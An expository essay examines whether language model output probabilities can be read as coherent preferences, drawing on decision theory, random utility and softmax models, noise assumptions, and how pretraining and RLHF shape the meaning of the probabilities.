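# Whether language model output probabilities encode coherent preferences, and how decoding relates to them

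## What does a language model output, and what is a preference?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every unit of text that could come next. Chatbots and AI agents run on such models. A second piece of software, the decoder, uses the probabilities to pick a unit, adds it to the text and runs the model again. When the text is a question with two options, the probabilities determine how likely the system is to name each one. Some researchers now treat these probabilities as evidence of what the model prefers. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, take the raw scores behind the probabilities as a utility index, the kind of number economists attach to options. They estimate how risk-averse each of twelve models is from those scores, or from repeated answers where a company hides the scores.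 Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, are more cautious and argue that people already mistake the same probabilities for the chances of events in the world.

Whether a language model's output probabilities can be read as preferences depends on what those probabilities are, which is a matter of engineering, and on what a preference is, which is a matter of decision theory.

### From text to a probability

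Models read and emit tokens. A token is a unit of text such as a word, part of a word or a letter label, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, lay out what happens at a single step. The network condenses the text so far into a list of numbers. It compares that list with a learned list for each token in the vocabulary, and each comparison yields the token's logit, a raw score that can be positive or negative. The softmax function then makes each token's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit:

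$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits.

In a forced choice, a prompt offers option x under the label "A" and option y under the label "B", and asks for one letter. Suppose the logit of "A" is 2 and the logit of "B" is 1. If we count only these two labels, the probability of "A" is $e^2/(e^2+e^1) = 7.39/10.11$, or 0.73, and the probability of "B" is 0.27. The log-odds gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Here it is 1, which equals the difference between the logits.

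Counting only the two labels is a simplification, because softmax also gives some probability to other tokens in the vocabulary, such as "I" or "Neither". If one such token has a logit of 0 and the rest are negligible, the probability of "A" drops to 0.67 and that of "B" to 0.24. The ratio between them doesn't change, so researchers usually discard the other tokens and rescale the two probabilities to sum to 1.

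The output text depends on the decoder. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step, so here it gives "A" every time. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so it gives "A" in about 73 runs out of 100. The decoder can also divide the logits by a number called the temperature before softmax. Low temperatures sharpen the distribution and high ones flatten it. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example with four tokens, the same logits give the most probable token a probability of 0.64 at temperature 1, 0.87 at temperature 0.5 and 0.45 at temperature 2. After the decoder adds a token to the text, the model computes probabilities for the next one, so an answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred steps.

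The decoder adds the deliberate randomness. Given the same weights, text and numerical conditions, the network returns the same logits every time. The 0.73 is therefore a fixed property of this model on this prompt at temperature 1, not a sign that the network itself switches between x and y from run to run.

Pretraining adjusts the network so that its logits give high probability to the token that actually comes next across a huge body of text. Preference training then adjusts the network to favour responses that human raters, or a model trained on their judgements, score highly, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting point.

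### Preferences and the numbers attached to them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective evaluation that compares one thing with another and concerns value rather than fact. Formal treatments usually begin with weak preference, "at least as good as", and use it to define strict preference and indifference. An agent strictly prefers x to y if it holds x at least as good as y but does not hold y at least as good as x. It is indifferent if it holds each at least as good as the other.

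These comparisons form a ranking if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if the agent prefers x to y and y to z, it prefers x to z.

Completeness and transitivity are both open to objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates the objection to completeness with a comparison between making two more people literate and letting two more people reach the age of sixty. A thoughtful person may prefer neither option without thinking them equally good, which is called a preferential gap. An old example against transitivity involves a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so each seems as good as the next, yet the first and the last are plainly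 not equally good.

The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A will pay ten cents each time to swap her stamp for one she prefers. After three swaps she has her original stamp back and is thirty cents poorer.

If an agent's preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, we can give each option a number so that preferred options have higher numbers. These numbers, called ordinal utilities, represent only the order of the options, so their averages are meaningless. For example, an even chance of options with utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of options with utilities 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Relabelling the 5 as 10 keeps the options in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now has the higher average.

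Cardinal utilities are numbers whose differences can be compared, as well as their order. It isn't obvious how choices could reveal them. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that choices may show that someone prefers coffee to milk, but it is harder to see what would show that tea has twice the utility of coffee. Frank Ramsey found a way in 1926 using lotteries, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later rediscovered it. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until she is indifferent. If that happens at a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, her utility for Bangkok is three quarters of the way from her utility for Amsterdam to her utility for Cardiff.

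The zero point and unit of that scale are arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the ratios between intervals are not. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a scale exists exactly when preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them, however small, is worth taking. Independence requires that mixing the same third prize into two lotteries, with the same probability, leaves their ranking unchanged.

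All of this assumes that the agent gives one definite answer to each question. People don't, and mathematical psychologists developed theories that start from choice probabilities, the chance that someone picks x from a given menu. Nokia's *Utility Theory* (1988) presents these theories alongside the ordinal and expected-utility traditions. We can read such a probability directly from a language model without repeated questioning, and softmax has the form of the multinomial logit, a standard formula for choice probabilities in economics. But a choice probability alone doesn't determine how strong a preference is. Someone might pick x 73 times in 100 because she mildly prefers it, or because she strongly prefers it and often misreads the question.

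### What the 0.73 might be

The candidates are more varied for a language model. One is strength of preference, where x has the higher utility and the log-odds gap of 1 measures by how much. Buchanan and Foster assume that logits are utilities up to the choice of a zero point and a unit, with the same unit in every prompt they compare. A gap of 2 between two other options would then mean twice the difference in utility. Without this assumption, the 0.73 supports at most the claim that x ranks above y.

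The number might instead be a forecast of text. If 73 percent of the documents containing such a question continued with "A", a perfectly pretrained model would output 0.73, and the number would describe the people who wrote the documents. Wagner and Abend give the example of a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. When a model completes a sentence about the toss, its probability for "heads" reflects how often people write that word, which need not be 60 percent of the time. To maximize the chance of guessing correctly, a model should put all its probability on heads, the more likely outcome. They argue that to get the 60 percent, one should ask the model to state the probability in its answer.

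A probability could also express a belief. If a question has a correct answer, such as which of two bridges is longer, 0.73 could be the model's confidence in its answer. We can test this by checking whether the model is right about 73 percent of the time when it gives that figure. Believing that one bridge is longer is different from preferring it, but a prompt asking which option is "better" could elicit either a belief or a preference, since the model may be estimating which option most people would call better.

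The 0.73 could also reflect a bias towards picking "A". *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a bias towards the label, perhaps because "A" is a common token in English, from a bias towards a place in the list. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a bias towards "A" across 43 models that persisted when the options were in random order. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry them out. They found large position biases in several of the models and had to estimate these separately. If x and y swap labels and "A" still gets 0.73, the original answer carried no information about x and y.

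Each of these readings can be partly right about the same gap of 1, and that number alone isn't enough to separate their contributions.

### Why one prompt cannot show coherence

Suppose we add a third option, z, under the label "C", with a logit of 0. Ranked by logit, x is above y and y is above z, so x is above z. This ranking has to be transitive because logits are real numbers, and any list of real numbers has an order. The logits of "banana", "the" and a semicolon also form a complete and transitive ranking, as would the logits of a network with random weights.

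Coherence is a substantive question only across prompts. Suppose a model is asked to compare x with y in one prompt, y with z in another, and z with x in a third. The model computes separate logits for each prompt, so the score x gets against y need not match the score it gets against z. The model could give 0.73 to x over y, 0.73 to y over z and 0.73 to z over x. The probabilities within each prompt would be valid, but the three preferences together would form a cycle that no utility function can reproduce. Buchanan and Foster similarly note that the axioms they test are "not mechanical consequences of the architecture".

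Passing such a test on a single triple is weak evidence of coherence, because random choices usually pass too. Three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so flipping a fair coin for each comparison would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples on average. Wang and colleagues measure coherence by the frequency of cycles among random triples, which should be compared with this chance rate of one quarter.

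Other tests change something that ought not to matter, such as the labels or the wording of the question. The experimenter can also add a third option and check whether the odds between the first two stay the same, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. It can be hard to tell which changes ought not to matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences describes a dinner guest who declines the last apple in the basket but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. Her choices look contradictory, but she is being polite, and taking the last piece of fruit is a different act from taking one of two.

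The philosopher John Broome generalises the remedy by including the context in the description of an option whenever the context changes how an agent sees that option. This treats the guest fairly, but if applied without limit, it would make "x when listed first" and "x when listed second" two different options, and no pattern of answers could count as incoherent. Anyone who tests a model therefore has to decide beforehand which differences between prompts may legitimately change the answer.

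### Representing choices and explaining them

If a model passes every such test, a utility function represents its choices, meaning that one could reproduce them from numbers assigned to the options. But a ten-line program that always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet would also pass. Its choices are complete and transitive, and they don't change with labels, order or added alternatives. Its utility function is the negative of each option's alphabetical rank, yet few people would conclude that the program likes the options it picks.

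According to the Encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory*, rational agents "merely act as if" they maximise expected utility and need not do so explicitly. An agent may also satisfy the axioms while some other formula fits its psychology better, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*. Treating the utilities as the actual cause of the choices is a further step, an inference to the best explanation.

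Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. On the strict version of that view, having preferences is nothing more than making choices that a ranking can represent. Completeness then holds automatically, since a forced choice always yields some answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. Mentalists go further and deny that machines, plants and institutions have preferences, because their behaviour may look like choice from a ranking with no state of mind behind it.

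Functionalists take a preference to be whatever plays the right role in weighing alternatives and moving the agent to act, so whether a machine has preferences is an empirical question. One test, from the philosopher Don Ross, is whether attributing a preference lets us explain or predict behavior that we otherwise couldn't. The alphabet program fails this test because we can already predict everything it does from the rule "pick the first in the alphabet".

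Wang and colleagues study dispositions to choose and leave consciousness aside. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) looks for something inside the network that could explain a model's choices. They first fit utilities to the pairwise task choices of two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They then train a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the network's internal activations, to predict those utilities. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The paper tests whether this direction predicts choices across tasks and contexts, whether activation along it changes when the model's evaluation of a task changes, and whether shifting the activations along it changes what the model chooses. The last test bears most directly on explanation, because a utility function that only summarises past choices does not identify anything inside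 the network that an experimenter could change.

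## Can token probabilities be read as utilities?

Economists have used the softmax formula for about half a century to describe how people choose. In their random utility models, an option's utility has a fixed part and a random part, and a person picks the option with the highest total. Because language models also use softmax, Buchanan and Foster treat a model's logits as the fixed part of utility and the randomness of sampling as the random part. The match is exact, but it is equally exact for any probability distribution without zeros, so it can't show that a model has preferences. The size of the preference behind a given probability also depends on what we assume about the random part.

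### How noisy utilities produce softmax

Suppose again that "A" has a logit of 2 and "B" a logit of 1. For each choice, we draw a separate random number for each label, add it to that label's logit, and pick the label with the higher total. With draws of 0.3 for "A" and 0.9 for "B", the totals are 2.3 and 1.9, so we pick "A". With draws of −0.2 and 1.5, the totals are 1.8 and 2.5, so we pick "B". How often we pick each label in the long run depends on the distribution of the draws.

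The result is softmax if the draws come independently from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that a Gumbel draw falls below $t$ is $F(t)=\exp(-e^{-t})$, and the density is $f(t)=e^{-t}\exp(-e^{-t})$. Option $i$ wins with a total of $t$ when its own draw equals $t-z_i$ and every other option's total falls below $t$. Because the draws are independent, we can multiply these terms and then integrate over all values of $t$:

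$$P(i)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} f(t-z_i)\prod_{j\neq i}F(t-z_j)\,dt$$

Every option contributes a factor $\exp(-e^{z_j}e^{-t})$. Multiplying these factors adds their exponents, so we can write $S=\sum_j e^{z_j}$ and substitute $s=e^{-t}$:

$$P(i)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{z_i}e^{-t}\exp(-Se^{-t})\,dt=e^{z_i}\int_0^{\infty}e^{-Ss}\,ds=\frac{e^{z_i}}{S}$$

This is softmax, and "A" is chosen 73 percent of the time. A decoder can sample a token without drawing Gumbel noise, but its output has the same distribution as if it did. Dividing the logits by a temperature has the same effect as multiplying the noise by that temperature.

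*Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2015) credits this result to E. Holman and A. A. J. Marley. The economist Daniel McFadden turned the formula into a method for estimating utilities from choices, which he called conditional logit in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). The researcher describes each option by attributes such as price and travel time, and estimates how much each attribute adds to utility. McFadden's later survey, *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), traces the approach to choice theory from around 1960 and to a practical problem about how highway routes are selected.

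Part of that theory came from the psychologist Duncan Luce, who had derived the same formula from an axiom in 1959. Luce's choice axiom requires the odds between two options to be the same in every menu that contains both, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. If every option has some chance of being picked and we observe enough different menus, the axiom holds exactly when we can assign each option a positive number so that the probabilities in every menu are proportional to these numbers. The logarithms of the numbers correspond to logits.

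In a language model, discarding some tokens and rescaling the probabilities of the rest always satisfies the axiom. Adding an option to the prompt can violate it, because the network then computes new logits.

### Why the theorem shows no preference

If a town has sun on 60 percent of days, cloud on 30 percent and rain on 10 percent, the logarithms of these frequencies (−0.51, −1.20 and −2.30) can be treated as utilities. Adding Gumbel noise to each utility and picking the highest total reproduces the frequencies exactly, even though the weather has no preferences.

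In their conference talk *Do LLMs Have a Utility Function?*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) call the match between softmax and conditional logit "a formal equivalence, not a metaphor". That is correct, but the match is no evidence of preference, because the same formula fits the weather equally well, and the weather has no preferences. McFadden noted that statisticians had developed the formula separately for bioassay, which measures the potency of a substance by its effect on living things. He added that researchers could use or misuse the formula without any theory of choice.

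The formula becomes testable when the same utilities have to fit several menus. For pairs of options, it is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one option to another equal the difference of their scores. Suppose a model picks x over y with probability 0.73, and y over z with probability 0.73. Each choice has log-odds of about 1, so if each option has one fixed utility, the log-odds of x over z must be about 2, which is a probability of 0.88. Transitivity alone requires only a probability above 0.5. A model that gave 0.60 would therefore have a consistent ranking, but no set of fixed utilities with Gumbel noise could reproduce its probabilities.

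### How large is a utility gap?

Only differences between logits in the same prompt affect choices, so a logit of 12 for x in one prompt and 9 for w in another doesn't show that the model prefers x to w.

The utility gap implied by a choice rate depends on the assumed noise distribution. If each option's utility has independent standard Gumbel noise, the difference between the two noise terms has a logistic distribution, and a 73 percent choice rate implies a gap of 1. A Thurstonian model uses normally distributed noise instead, and if that noise is independent with a variance of 1 for each option, the same choice rate implies a gap of about 0.87.

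The gaps don't all shrink in the same proportion, so this is not just a change of unit. McFadden lists four formulas that researchers have used to turn a utility gap into a choice probability, each corresponding to a different distribution of noise. The table applies them to two choice rates, 73 percent and 99.3 percent. Its last column gives the predicted probability of choosing x over z when x is chosen over y, and y over z, with probability 0.73 each.

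| Noise in the utility difference | Gap at 73% | Gap at 99.3% | Ratio of the gaps | Predicted x over z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, with a range of 1 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 2.1 | 0.96 |
| Normal, with a variance of 1 per option | 0.87 | 3.50 | 4.0 | 0.89 |
| Logistic | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.0 | 0.88 |
| Cauchy, which has very heavy tails | 0.89 | 47.6 | 54 | 0.84 |

So a preference that shows up 99.3 percent of the time could be twice as strong as one that shows up 73 percent of the time, or 54 times as strong. The two choice rates can't show which ratio is right, because every row reproduces both rates. Comparisons among three or more options can rule out some rows, but the logistic and normal models make almost the same prediction (0.88 and 0.89). If a language model's answers shift a little with the wording, they won't be consistent enough to tell those two apart.

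### What choice rates show without assumptions about noise

Despite their differences, all four rows imply that an option picked more than half the time has the higher utility. But this depends on an assumption about the distribution of the noise. Without one, choice frequencies reveal nothing about preferences. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) start from this result in *Time Will Tell* and describe it as well known to specialists.

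Someone can choose one option more often than another even though its average utility is lower. Suppose she chooses between x and y many times, and x has the higher utility by 1 on 73 percent of occasions, while y has the higher utility by 4 on the other 27 percent. She picks x 73 percent of the time, but the utility of x minus the utility of y averages 0.73 × 1 − 0.27 × 4 = −0.35. A random utility model defines the underlying preference by this average, so according to the model she prefers y.

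Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that ordinary assumptions about risk can produce the same pattern. An agent chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery with a one-in-twenty chance of paying 20. Her attitude to risk varies between occasions, and she takes the sure payment 60 percent of the time. The lottery's utility is at most 0.83 lower than the sure payment's when she is cautious, but can be as much as 2.31 higher when she is bold. Her average utility is therefore slightly higher for the lottery, even though she usually turns it down.

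If the noise is symmetric, so that deviations in either direction are equally likely, the option picked more often has the higher utility. If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, a higher choice rate means a larger utility gap, so we can rank the gaps. To measure their sizes, we need to know the exact shape of the distribution. These assumptions affect results in practice. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite an analysis of gambling choices in which theories that depart from expected utility did better when the analysts assumed the noise had the same variance in every choice, but expected utility did just as well when they let the variance differ.

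One proposal for getting around this problem in people is to use response times. Easy choices tend to be fast, so a slow choice suggests a small utility difference. If, at every point in time, x has been chosen at least as often as y up to that point, then x has at least as high a utility, whatever the shape of the noise. This method doesn't carry over to a forced choice by a standard language model, because the network does the same amount of computation for one token whether the options are close or far apart. A model that writes out its reasoning takes longer on some questions, but before using the length of its reasoning as a response time, researchers would have to show that the length shrinks as the utility difference grows.

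We know the distribution of the noise in a language model's choices when we sample repeatedly from one fixed prompt, because the decoder produces that noise, but not when the variation comes from the prompts. If a model decoded greedily picks x under 73 of 100 wordings, the noise is the effect of those wordings on the logits, and there's no reason to expect it to be Gumbel or even symmetric.

### Reliability, strength and risk

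Calling a log-odds gap a "cardinal utility" can mean at least three things. The gap could measure how reliably the model picks one option over the other, how much better one option is than the other according to the model's preferences, or where the options lie on a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility scale. Probabilities measure reliability directly, but the other two interpretations are separate claims.

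Someone can choose one option over another very reliably while preferring it only slightly, if it is obviously better. Suppose someone can't decide between a week in Lisbon and a week in Oslo, and picks each half the time. Offered the week in Oslo or the same week plus one pound, she takes the extra pound 99 percent of the time, a log-odds gap of 4.6. If these gaps measured differences in fixed utilities, she would also choose Oslo plus a pound over Lisbon 99 percent of the time. She surely wouldn't, because one pound would hardly affect her choice between the two cities.

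The two Oslo trips are easy to compare because they are identical apart from the pound. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) points out that several standard models, including Luce's, leave out how differentiated the options are, and proposes a model in which this can vary from pair to pair. In a language model, then, a very large logit gap might show only that the options were easy to compare.

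Strength of preference can also differ from von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Suppose someone says that a second £1,000 would matter to her exactly as much as the first. On a scale of strength, £1,000 then lies halfway between nothing and £2,000. But she dislikes risk, and won't swap a sure £1,000 for a gamble between nothing and £2,000 unless the chance of winning is at least 70 percent. Her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for £1,000 is therefore 70 percent of the way from her utility for nothing to her utility for £2,000. Some economists would answer that her remark means nothing beyond choices like this one, in which case the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale is the only one.

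There is some evidence that people choose more reliably between options that differ more in von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe a 1951 experiment in which Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee offered people bets. They treated bets that a person accepted about half the time as points of indifference, and used these to work out the person's utilities for sums of money. In the remaining decisions, people picked the option with the higher utility more often as the utility difference grew. Mosteller and Nogee could test this because they had measured utility separately from those decisions. If we define utility as the log-odds gap from the start, we have no separate measure of utility to compare with the log-odds.

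### Duplicated options

In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu objected that Luce's axiom fails when a menu contains near-copies of the same option. Suppose a prompt offers a concert ticket and a book, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The experimenter then adds a second copy of the book with a different cover. Luce's axiom requires the odds between the ticket and the original book to stay even. Since the two copies are equally good, all three options must then have equal probability, and the ticket falls from 0.5 to 0.33. It would make more sense to keep the ticket at 0.5 and give each copy 0.25, but that would break the axiom by changing the odds between the ticket and the original book from even to two to one.

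The Gumbel derivation explains the odd result. Each copy of the book gets an independent draw of noise, so the book has two chances to score higher than the ticket. If both copies shared the same draw, the ticket's probability would stay at 0.5.

Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called Luce's condition "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a model with correlated noise, but it was hard to compute. Two years earlier, McFadden had reported that the probabilities for a general model with normal noise were easy to compute for three options, difficult for four or five, and impractical beyond that. Conditional logit was popular largely because it was easy to compute, so its popularity is weak evidence that softmax describes how anyone chooses.

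A language model can avoid Debreu's problem because it computes each logit from the whole menu. It can assign 0.5 to the ticket and 0.25 to each book by lowering each book's logit by 0.69 relative to the ticket's. But this makes it harder to read logits as utilities. The original book's logit drops relative to the ticket's even though the book hasn't changed, so the logit can't be the utility of the book alone. If the logits stayed fixed when the copy was added, the ticket's probability would fall from 1/2 to 1/3 just because the book was also offered with a new cover.

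### Randomness as part of the goal

In the random utility model, the agent would always pick the better option if it weren't for the noise. But softmax also follows from a model in which the agent is better off choosing at random. Suppose an agent can pick any set of probabilities $p$ over its options, and wants to maximise expected utility plus a bonus for spreading its choices:

$$\sum_i p_i u_i-\eta\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

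The second term, including its minus sign, is $\eta$ times the entropy of $p$, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one option to another brings no gain, so $u_i-\eta\log p_i$ is the same for every option. Therefore $p_i$ is proportional to $\exp(u_i/\eta)$, which is softmax with temperature $\eta$.

When two options have utilities of 2 and 1 and $\eta=1$, always picking the better one scores 2.00, with no entropy bonus. Flipping a fair coin scores 2.19, from 1.50 in expected utility and 0.69 in entropy. Picking the better option 73 percent of the time gives the highest possible score, 2.31, from 1.73 in expected utility and 0.58 in entropy, so by this standard the 27 percent of choices that go to the worse option aren't mistakes.

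Fudenberg and colleagues treat this as a special case of a wider family of models and discuss several reasons why an agent might behave this way. The agent may be unsure of its own utilities and randomise as a hedge, and they cite experiments suggesting that people do sometimes randomise deliberately. Or avoiding errors may take effort, so the agent accepts a few. We cannot tell from any set of softmax choices whether an agent is hedging, saving effort or subject to Gumbel noise. The reason matters when deciding which decoding rule respects a model's preferences. Greedy decoding removes the randomness, which helps if it is error but gives a worse result if the spread is part of the goal.

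Replacing noise with a bonus doesn't solve the problem of measuring gaps either, because the implied gap depends on the form of the bonus. Fudenberg and colleagues mention an alternative bonus, due to John Harsanyi, equal to the sum of the logarithms of the agent's probabilities. With that bonus and the same weight of 1, a 73 percent choice rate implies a utility gap of 2.35 instead of 1.

The person running a language model's decoder usually sets the temperature, so the network doesn't set the amount of randomisation at that point. The entropy reading is more plausible if training itself pushed the probabilities towards an objective of this form.

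### Is a model's utility index observed directly?

Buchanan and Foster argue that language models remove the main difficulty of studying human choice. Economists see only what people choose, so they have to estimate utilities under an assumed distribution of noise. With an open-weight model, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, a researcher can read off the logits after running the network once. These logits have no sampling error and don't depend on temperature.

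This is a real advantage. In terms of the table above, the researcher no longer needs to guess which kind of noise turned a gap into a choice rate, because the gap itself is on the screen. But it's a gap between the scores for writing "A" and writing "B". To get from there to the utilities of the two options, Buchanan and Foster need their assumption of a common unit:

$$u_i(x)=\kappa V_i(x)+\zeta(x)$$

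$u_i(x)$ is the logit of label $i$ in prompt $x$, and $V_i(x)$ is the utility of the option with that label. The term $\zeta(x)$ can differ between prompts but is the same for every label within a prompt, so it cancels in the differences between logits. $\kappa$ converts units of utility into units of logit.

If $V_i(x)$ can be anything, the equation is always true, because we can call the logit the utility and set $\kappa$ to 1. The equation constrains the logits only if $V$ depends on the options in a definite way. In their investment task, Buchanan and Foster assume that the utility of a portfolio is its expected return minus a penalty for risk, and they estimate the size of the penalty. They also assume that any preference for the label "A" adds the same amount to every gap. The penalty is estimated from the ratio of two slopes, so $\kappa$ cancels as long as it is the same throughout.

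The scale relating log-probability gaps to utility differences might vary between prompts. If a model shows a gap of 1 between two portfolios and a gap of 2 between two others, the difference in utility may still be the same for both pairs, and something in the second prompt, such as rounder numbers, may have widened the gap. Those two gaps alone can't rule this out.

The straight-line assumption also matters for the link to von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Buchanan and Foster justify the assumption by noting that any two von Neumann–Morgenstern scales for the same preferences differ only in their zero point and unit. That's correct, but it applies only if the logits already form such a scale. Consider three lotteries with a 25, 50 and 75 percent chance of the same prize, and nothing otherwise. Their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are evenly spaced. A model could rank them in the same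 order with logits of 1, 2 and 3 or with logits of 0.25, 1 and 2.25, but only the first set is evenly spaced and so forms a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale. An experimenter can test for this by checking whether the gaps between logits are proportional to the differences in the chance of the prize.

Buchanan and Foster observe logits directly, and whether these are utilities depends on an assumption that could be false. Some of their results count against it, since adding a clearly inferior third portfolio sometimes changed the logit gap between the other two, even though those two portfolios were unchanged.

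## What does training make the probabilities mean?

Whether a logit gap can measure utility depends partly on how the model was trained. Pretraining fits the network to existing text, so its probabilities are forecasts of how text continues. Later stages train the network towards answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. These stages add something closer to a preference to those forecasts, and the final probabilities don't show how much of a logit gap comes from each.

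### Why pretraining produces forecasts

During pretraining, the network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its penalty, called the log loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 for that token gives a penalty of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty.

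Take the earlier case in which 73 percent of the documents containing a question continue with "A", and suppose the rest continue with "B". If the model gives "A" a probability of $p$, its average loss on this question is

$$-0.73\log p-0.27\log(1-p)$$

This is 0.69 at $p=0.5$, 0.58 at $p=0.73$ and 0.70 at $p=0.9$. At $p=1$ it is infinite, because "B" does sometimes come next. The minimum is at exactly 0.73. More generally, if the true frequencies are $q_i$, the average loss exceeds its lowest possible value by

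$$\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

This sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, so the best strategy is to output the true frequencies.

A high probability from a pretrained model therefore means that the text is likely to come next, not that it is better or true. A popular misconception can be more probable than the correct answer. Wagner and Abend mention a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of yellow bananas.

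A forecast can still reflect preferences, but they belong to the people in the documents, just as an election forecast reflects the voters' preferences and not the forecaster's. Most prompts that researchers write never occurred in the training text, so it contains no frequencies for what follows them, and the network has to extrapolate from similar passages.

### Different uses need different distributions

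Wagner and Abend (ICML 2026) argued that the distribution a language model should output depends on what the user wants. Generating natural-sounding text requires the frequencies of real text, while answering a question requires giving the best answer every time. Estimating the chance of an event requires the event's actual probability, which may differ from both.

One of their examples uses the phrase "The keys to the cabinet". Suppose that "are" follows it in 80 percent of texts. A model that simply continues the phrase should give "are" a probability of 0.8. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to follow, the model should give "are" a probability close to 1, because it is the correct answer. Both numbers can be right, although earlier researchers had treated a difference between them as an error by the model.

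The same reasoning changes how we should interpret a model's confidence. As with the coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, a model is right most often if it always gives the likelier answer. It can therefore assign a probability near 1 to an answer that has a 60 percent chance of being correct. Studies that compare these two numbers tend to conclude that models are overconfident. Wagner and Abend call this a category error, because the output probability is meant to indicate which answer to give, not how likely that answer is to be right.

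Training moves a model between these uses. After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model on example instructions with good responses. The loss is the same as before, so the probabilities are still forecasts, but of what the writers of those responses would say. Reinforcement learning then scores individual answers. The scores don't reward spreading probability over several answers, so a model gets the highest average score by always giving the best one.

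Wagner and Abend's remedy is to have the model state the probability in its answer. They call this "the only theoretically sound method" in the abstract on the conference's site, but "a theoretically sound method" in the abstract of their May 2026 preprint. The preprint's wording is easier to defend, because by their own analysis token probabilities can match the chances of events if the training text consists of faithful reports. They also accept that models' stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated.

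Their paper is about events, but its argument also applies to preferences. Suppose a model has learned that x is slightly better than y, and training has rewarded it only for naming the better option. It should then name x every time, just as it would if x were far better, so its probability of naming x would not show how much better x is. Preference training usually includes a penalty that keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1, but the penalty also makes them depend on the model's probabilities before that training.

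### Reward with a penalty for leaving the reference model

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these labels to fit a reward model, a separate network that scores each answer. They fit it as a Bradley–Terry model, so the first answer's score minus the second's should equal the log-odds that an annotator picks the first. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers while staying close to the reference model, usually the language model as it was after fine-tuning on example responses.

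For a single prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability the model gives to answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the probability under the reference model, and $r(y)$ the reward. Training aims to maximise

$$J=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how much it costs. To find the maximum, define a new distribution

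$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. If we substitute this for $r(y)$ in $J$, the reference probabilities cancel:

$$J=\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The sum is another KL divergence, so it is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise. The best distribution is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and is then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this derivation. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates it in a short proof and notes that it was already known in control research.

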